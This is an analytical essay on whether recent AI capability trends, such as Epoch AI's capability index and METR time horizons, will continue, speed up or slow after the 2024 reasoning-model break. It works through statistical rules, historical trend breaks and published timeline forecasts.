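Neither catching up nor a single step explains Fable 5.2 very well. Anthropic already had the lead in June, and Fable 5.2 then added more than 11 points in five months. Even if three of those points came from changes to the index, the rest would amount to about 20 points a year.

A bent line fitted to the 13 record-setting reasoning models gives a similar result for the whole frontier. With the bend at GPT-5 Pro, to match METR's dividing date, the slope rises 1.4-fold, from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year. The squared error falls by 29%, but the straight line still has the better BIC by 0.7, which is close to a tie. Adding Fable 5.2 at 174 raises the later slope to about 20 points a year, and the bent line then has the better BIC by 7. That fairly clear result depends on one score from a newer version of the index, which is a good reason not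 to rely on it yet.

The trend that began with reasoning models was nearly straight for its first 21 months. A single line accounts for about 98% of the variation in record scores from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and no record is more than 2.2 points away from it. GPT-6 Astra's score, whether taken as 166 or 169, also falls within the line's forecast interval for any date that autumn. The trend therefore held well for about two years, and if it has now broken, growth has become faster.

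The next few records should help decide this. If the September line still holds, Fable 5.2 came earlier than the trend predicted, and the top score should stop rising for a while, much as it did in summer 2026, until the line reaches Fable 5.2's score in spring 2027. A score above about 176 before the New Year would fall outside the interval, and several such scores in a row would be hard to explain without a second break.

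## Arguing from the earlier breaks to the reasoning era

A forecaster who treats the deep learning break of 2010 as a reason to trust the line through reasoning models is relying on an argument of roughly this form:

1. Trends in AI have broken before.
2. Each break settled into a stable new trend.
3. The 2024 break resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter for forecasting.
4. So the slope measured since 2024 is the best guide to the next few years.

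Trends in AI compute and capability have broken before. It is less clear that they then settled in a way a forecaster could have used at the time. The resemblance between 2024 and the earlier cases is the weakest part of the argument.

### A small and selected sample

Training compute began growing faster around 2010, however one counts the models. The evidence for the other breaks is weaker. Most of the jump proposed for 2015–2016 has disappeared from the revised data. The slowdowns of about 2018 and 2020 are hard to treat as separate events, because the largest language models had joined the frontier by 2020. All these cases come from overlapping versions of one dataset, and analysts chose which dates to examine after seeing the data.

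Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, shows how little such a record could prove. After s successes in n cases, it estimates the chance of another success as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If three earlier breaks had all settled, the next would have an 80% chance of settling. The chance would be 67% if there had been only one break and it had settled, and 50% if one of two had settled. Even these figures assume that the cases are independent draws from the same population, which they are not.

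A weaker version of the argument needs only one good case. Compute growth since 2010 shows that a much steeper trend can last for more than fifteen years, so nobody can dismiss the post-2024 trend merely because it is new and steep. But this case establishes only that lasting breaks are possible, and a forecaster needs to know how likely the post-2024 trend is to last.

### Recognising a settled trend in time

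Whether growth settled into a steady trend after a break depends on which models the analyst counts. This disagreement matters more for the history than for forecasting, because training compute has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since about 2020 in notable models, frontier models and language models alike.

Timing is a more serious problem. The compute trends settled, but several of the slopes that analysts measured in the first few years were badly wrong as forecasts of later growth. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time came from 63 months of data and was about right for those months. The reasoning trend in Epoch AI's September analysis covers only 21 months. An ordinary regression on the 13 record scores in Epoch AI's data puts the standard error of the slope, 14.2 points a year, at only about 0.6, so there is little doubt about how fast the index rose. But there was also little doubt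 in 2017 about how fast compute had risen, just before its growth slowed. A forecaster can therefore accept that the trend will settle after the 2024 break and still doubt that it will settle at 14.2 points a year.

METR's first, exploratory measurements of time horizons covered nine models from 2023 and 2024. The doubling time was about six months across both years but about three months for 2024 alone, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust. Partly for this reason, they built very short tasks that extend the record back to 2019. The longer record gives a much steadier slope, but that slope is right for forecasting only if the pace did not change during the period.

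### What the speed-up has in common with earlier ones

The early breaks were in compute, whereas the 2024 break was in capability, and little evidence links the two. One can argue that the long record of compute growth is still relevant because capability gains require compute. But the reasoning trend was faster than growth in total compute alone would suggest, and the question is whether the extra speed will last.

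The precedents also support different forecasts. If the 2024 break is like the one in 2010, when developers found something they could keep scaling for over a decade, the new slope should persist. If it is more like the catch-up growth of language models before 2020, part of the speed came from starting small and must fade. To choose between these precedents, a forecaster needs a theory of what caused the speed-up, and the list of past breaks adds little to the forecast once that theory is in place.

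A smaller and more recent episode shows how much depends on the cause. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, seemed to bring six months of progress in two on the company's own version of the capability index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers four explanations:

| Explanation | What a forecaster should then expect |
|---|---|
| A fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | The old line continues |
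| An unusually large increase in training compute | A jump in level, then the old slope |
| AI has learned general skills for long tasks | Growth keeps speeding up on such tasks |
| AI is making Anthropic's researchers much faster | Growth keeps speeding up generally |

The right-hand column mostly follows from the explanations themselves, although Todd states directly that the large training run brings future capability forward without allowing the same increase again. Todd found the first two explanations the most plausible but could not rule out any of the four, and the same jump in scores is compatible with all of them.

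### Feedback from AI that does AI research

None of the early breaks involved AI systems that could speed up AI research. If better models help researchers build the next models faster, the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. There would then be no reason to expect growth to settle at a constant slope, and earlier trends that did settle would be a poor guide.

Feedback probably did not cause the 2024 break. In September 2024 the longest measured time horizon was around twenty minutes, too short for models to do much research on their own. The objection is about what happens next, and its strength depends on how large the feedback effect is. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive by spring 2026. Because progress also needs compute, Todd calculates that this gain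 would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.4, and doubling the pace would take a sixfold gain in productivity. On the capability index, a 1.2-fold speed-up lasting two years would add about six points.

That reply was stronger in the spring than it is now. In November METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and tentatively credited AI assistance with most of the change. Either productivity rose severalfold in a few months, or other causes contributed more than METR thinks, or the earlier estimates were too low.

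Feedback also creates a risk of double counting. A slope measured in 2026 already includes whatever help AI gave researchers that year, so a forecaster who adds the full effect of AI assistance counts some of it twice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, corrected a similar error in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had assumed in its model that human researchers would achieve today's pace without AI, which made some of its predicted dates too early.

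### Four ways to extend the trend

The simplest rule is to continue the line fitted since the break. Epoch AI does this, but only as far as 1 January 2027. For longer extrapolations, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. The reasoning trend was 27 months old in December 2026, so by this rule it would last until about March 2029. A common formal version of the rule gives a trend that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. For the reasoning trend, the chance of lasting three more years is 43%.

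Another rule is to expect a return towards the older slope. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, argued that progress should slow towards its long-run average "starting about now", because the catch-up growth in reinforcement learning was nearing its end. Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. By November 2026 the record score was above the reasoning trend, so no slowdown had appeared in the first year.

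Others expect smooth acceleration, mainly because of an argument about time horizons. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues accept this argument. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* goes further and argues that growth is already faster than exponential for software tasks whose results are easy to check. A model that can notice and correct its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely, so each doubling is easier than the one before.

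A reader of Todd's post objects that people don't work like this, since a junior developer who can finish a task of several weeks alone is not necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a project for years. The argument from infinity also doesn't establish when the curve must bend. Kokotajlo preferred an accelerating curve on theoretical grounds but was reluctant to count the 2024 speed-up as evidence for it, because other benchmarks, which the theory does not cover, had sped up too. The statistical evidence doesn't settle the question, since several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best shape on individual measures in Epoch AI's April study.

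A small amount of acceleration makes a large difference. Suppose that the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

d × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

months. Going from a five-hour time horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours requires 8.6 doublings. If every doubling takes four months, that is 35 months. If each is 10% quicker than the last, it is 24 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each is 10% slower, it is 51 months. Over the first three doublings, which is about as much as recent data can show, the three cases differ by only a month or so either way.

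The remaining option is to mix these rules by giving each a probability. The AI Futures Project does a version of this by running its model many times with different settings. A mixture is the natural choice for anyone unsure of the cause, although the probabilities are mostly a matter of judgement.

### How published forecasts choose

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues forecast when the time horizon would reach a working month, or 167 hours. They based their central forecast on the slope for the whole period since 2019. They already had signs of faster growth, since OpenAI's o3 was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). But only seven of their frontier models dated from 2024 and 2025, and they thought fitting a curve with more parameters to twelve models was more likely to overfit than to predict well.

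Kwa and colleagues' main forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval of about two years. The 2024–2025 slope gave 2027 or even late 2026, which is outside that interval. The two results are consistent because the interval covers noise in the data and choices of method, whereas most of the uncertainty, they say, comes from possible changes in the trend and from whether the tasks resemble real work. They also considered whether training models to act as agents had given a one-time boost, and thought it more likely to raise the growth rate.

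Early results favoured the faster trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the 2019–2025 trend, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February, reached 14 hours, according to Todd. Any single time-horizon estimate is highly uncertain, but the researcher's forecasts for the year already looked much too conservative a month after they were made.

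The AI Futures Model predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company. Its original version estimates how capable such a system must be by extrapolating METR's time horizons, then adds the effects of compute, labour and AI assistance. The table shows how much the choice of slope affects this model's forecast and the one by Kwa and colleagues.

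| Forecast | Milestone | Slope | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Month-long tasks | 2019–2025 average | Mid-2029 |
| Kwa and colleagues | Month-long tasks | 2024–2025 only | 2027 or late 2026 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings | Automated Coder | Accelerating | 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings | Automated Coder | Exponential | 2034 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings | Automated Coder | Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 2030 |

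Kokotajlo doubted whether the other settings should stay the same when the slope changes, because the length of task that an Automated Coder must handle is also a guess. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that sets whether doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has only eight parameters. This makes its forecast easier to understand and criticise, but a forecaster must still choose a slope.

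Three months after publishing the model, its forecasters moved towards the recent slope. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. With other changes, this brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, which by itself brings the date forward by about six months at a constant four-month doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 has a one-hour horizon at that reliability, eleven doublings short of a working year, so cutting each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about 16 months.

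By the summer the project had become uneasy about relying on time horizons, partly because people disagree so much about whether horizon growth should accelerate. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combines time horizons with company revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the level for an Automated Coder at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

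This approach has a clearer endpoint, but its growth rate is estimated from an even shorter record. Surveys of Anthropic's employees showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The forecasters lengthened that to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the company's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of deference to colleagues. The three doubling times put the endpoint about 8, 15 and 21 months away. The update reports that all three measures gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, and treats this as some reason for confidence. The agreement is less persuasive because one person chose the settings for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

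### Illustration: the capability index in 2029

On Epoch AI's reasoning line, the best model scores about 170 on 1 January 2027. The table extends this by two years under different rules. These are worked examples, not predictions.

| After 1 January 2027 | Points a year | Score on 1 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Old slope returns | 6.4 | 183 |
| Old slope returns, estimated without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 192 |
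| Post-2024 slope continues | 14.2 | 198 |
| Slope rises steadily and has doubled by 2029 | 14.2 to 28.4 | 213 |
| Slope doubles at once | 28.4 | 227 |

The old slope and the doubled slope give scores 44 points apart, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The trend reaches a score of 198 in January 2028 if the slope doubles immediately, in January 2029 if it stays the same, and in mid-2031 if it falls to 6.4.

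Epoch AI's interval does not cover this range, because Epoch AI assumes that the line continues. For 1 January 2027, the interval runs from 166 to 176. If it kept widening as it does in late 2026, it would run from about 192 to 210 two years later, which excludes both 183 and 227.

### Illustration: breaks as random events

One way to allow for a change in the line is to treat breaks as random events with a constant average rate. Kokotajlo mentions a similar idea, that new paradigms might have some chance each year of changing the slope. If breaks occur λ times a year, the chance of none in t years is

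P = e^(−λt)

If we count three breaks in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026 (say 2010, 2018 and 2024), λ is 0.19 per year and the chance of no break in the next three years is 57%. Adding 2015–2016 and 2020 makes five breaks and lowers that chance to 39%.

Neither figure deserves much trust. Whether there were three breaks or five depends on whether the analyst accepts a disputed jump, and on whether a slowdown in language models counts separately from a slowdown at the frontier. Both counts also combine breaks in compute with breaks in capability. Capability alone has one accepted break in about five years of index scores, which gives a 55% chance of three years without a break. If the November 2026 scores mark a second break, that chance falls to 30%. Even if three is the right count, so few events leave the rate very uncertain. A 90% interval for λ runs from 0.05 to 0.48 breaks a year, so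 the chance of three years without a break could be anywhere from 86% down to 23%.

Counting breaks from 2010 adds a bias, because analysts chose that year for the break that happened in it. The count would include at least one break even if breaks almost never occurred. The usual correction is to start the period at that break but leave it out of the count.

| Breaks counted | Period | Chance of no break in three years |
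|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2010–2026 | 57% |
| 5 | 2010–2026 | 39% |
| 2 (leaving out 2010) | 2010–2026 | 69% |
| 4 (leaving out 2010) | 2010–2026 | 47% |
| 3 | 1952–2026 | 89% |

Going back to 1952 avoids choosing a start date because of a break, but the data before 2010 are so sparse that breaks could have gone unnoticed. The end date is not neutral, since people in 2026 are asking about breaks largely because one happened in 2024.

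The assumption that breaks occur at a constant rate is also doubtful. New hardware, budgets and training methods caused or plausibly caused the past breaks, so a forecaster who sees one of these changing should not use a historical average. The calculation also doesn't show whether the next break would speed growth up or slow it down. Growth sped up in 2010 and 2024 and slowed in 2018 and 2020, so the possibility of another break is a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to shift its central estimate.

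### Building a forecast that allows for breaks

A careful modeller would estimate the level and the slope separately. The trend line for older models reaches a score of only 160 in January 2029, which the best models passed in April 2026. Progress could return to the old slope, but not to the old line, because the record score would have to fall. For long forecasts, the slope matters much more than the level. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, time horizons start at o1's 39 minutes and double every 218 days, which puts month-long tasks 4.8 years away. Halving the starting level would delay them by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay them by 4.8 years.

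The slope should be estimated from more than the latest few models. When Anthropic fitted a bent line to its own scores after Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.9 times the old one with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times with the break at Opus 4.6, the next Opus release. A modeller who cannot justify one break date over the other should extrapolate from both slopes or from neither.

Intervals should then include the chance of another break. Suppose a modeller gives a 50% probability to the present slope from January 2027, 25% to the old slope and 25% to a doubled one. The average for January 2029 is 202, only four points above the simple extrapolation, but the three scenarios range from the low 180s to the high 220s. Later breaks have smaller effects. If the slope changed in January 2028, the January 2029 score would be 191 with the old slope or 213 with a doubled one. Intervals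 should be wider still to allow for unknown errors in the model. One contributor to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cut the model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its probability of nearly 90% by 2035 to 80%, because the originals seemed too confident.

Scores from new models can then change the probability assigned to each slope. If record scores typically fall within 3.5 points of the correct trend line, a record exactly on the present trend in mid-2027 would raise that trend's probability from 50% to about 75%. A record on the same trend in January 2028 would, by itself, raise it from 50% to about 96%. Another year of scores would therefore largely show which of these three slopes is correct, but not whether the next break was close.

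This test works only if the modeller writes the forecast down in advance and sticks to one version of the index, since its scores drift. Separate tests for different skills would also help. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of growth on the reasoning line, so a model can be ahead of the trend in one field and behind it in another.

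Time horizons may not provide such a test for much longer. When Todd was writing, the longest task in METR's set took people about 30 hours, and longer tasks cost far more to build and time. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have nearly stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, which would leave forecasters unable to tell steady exponential growth from the start of faster growth.
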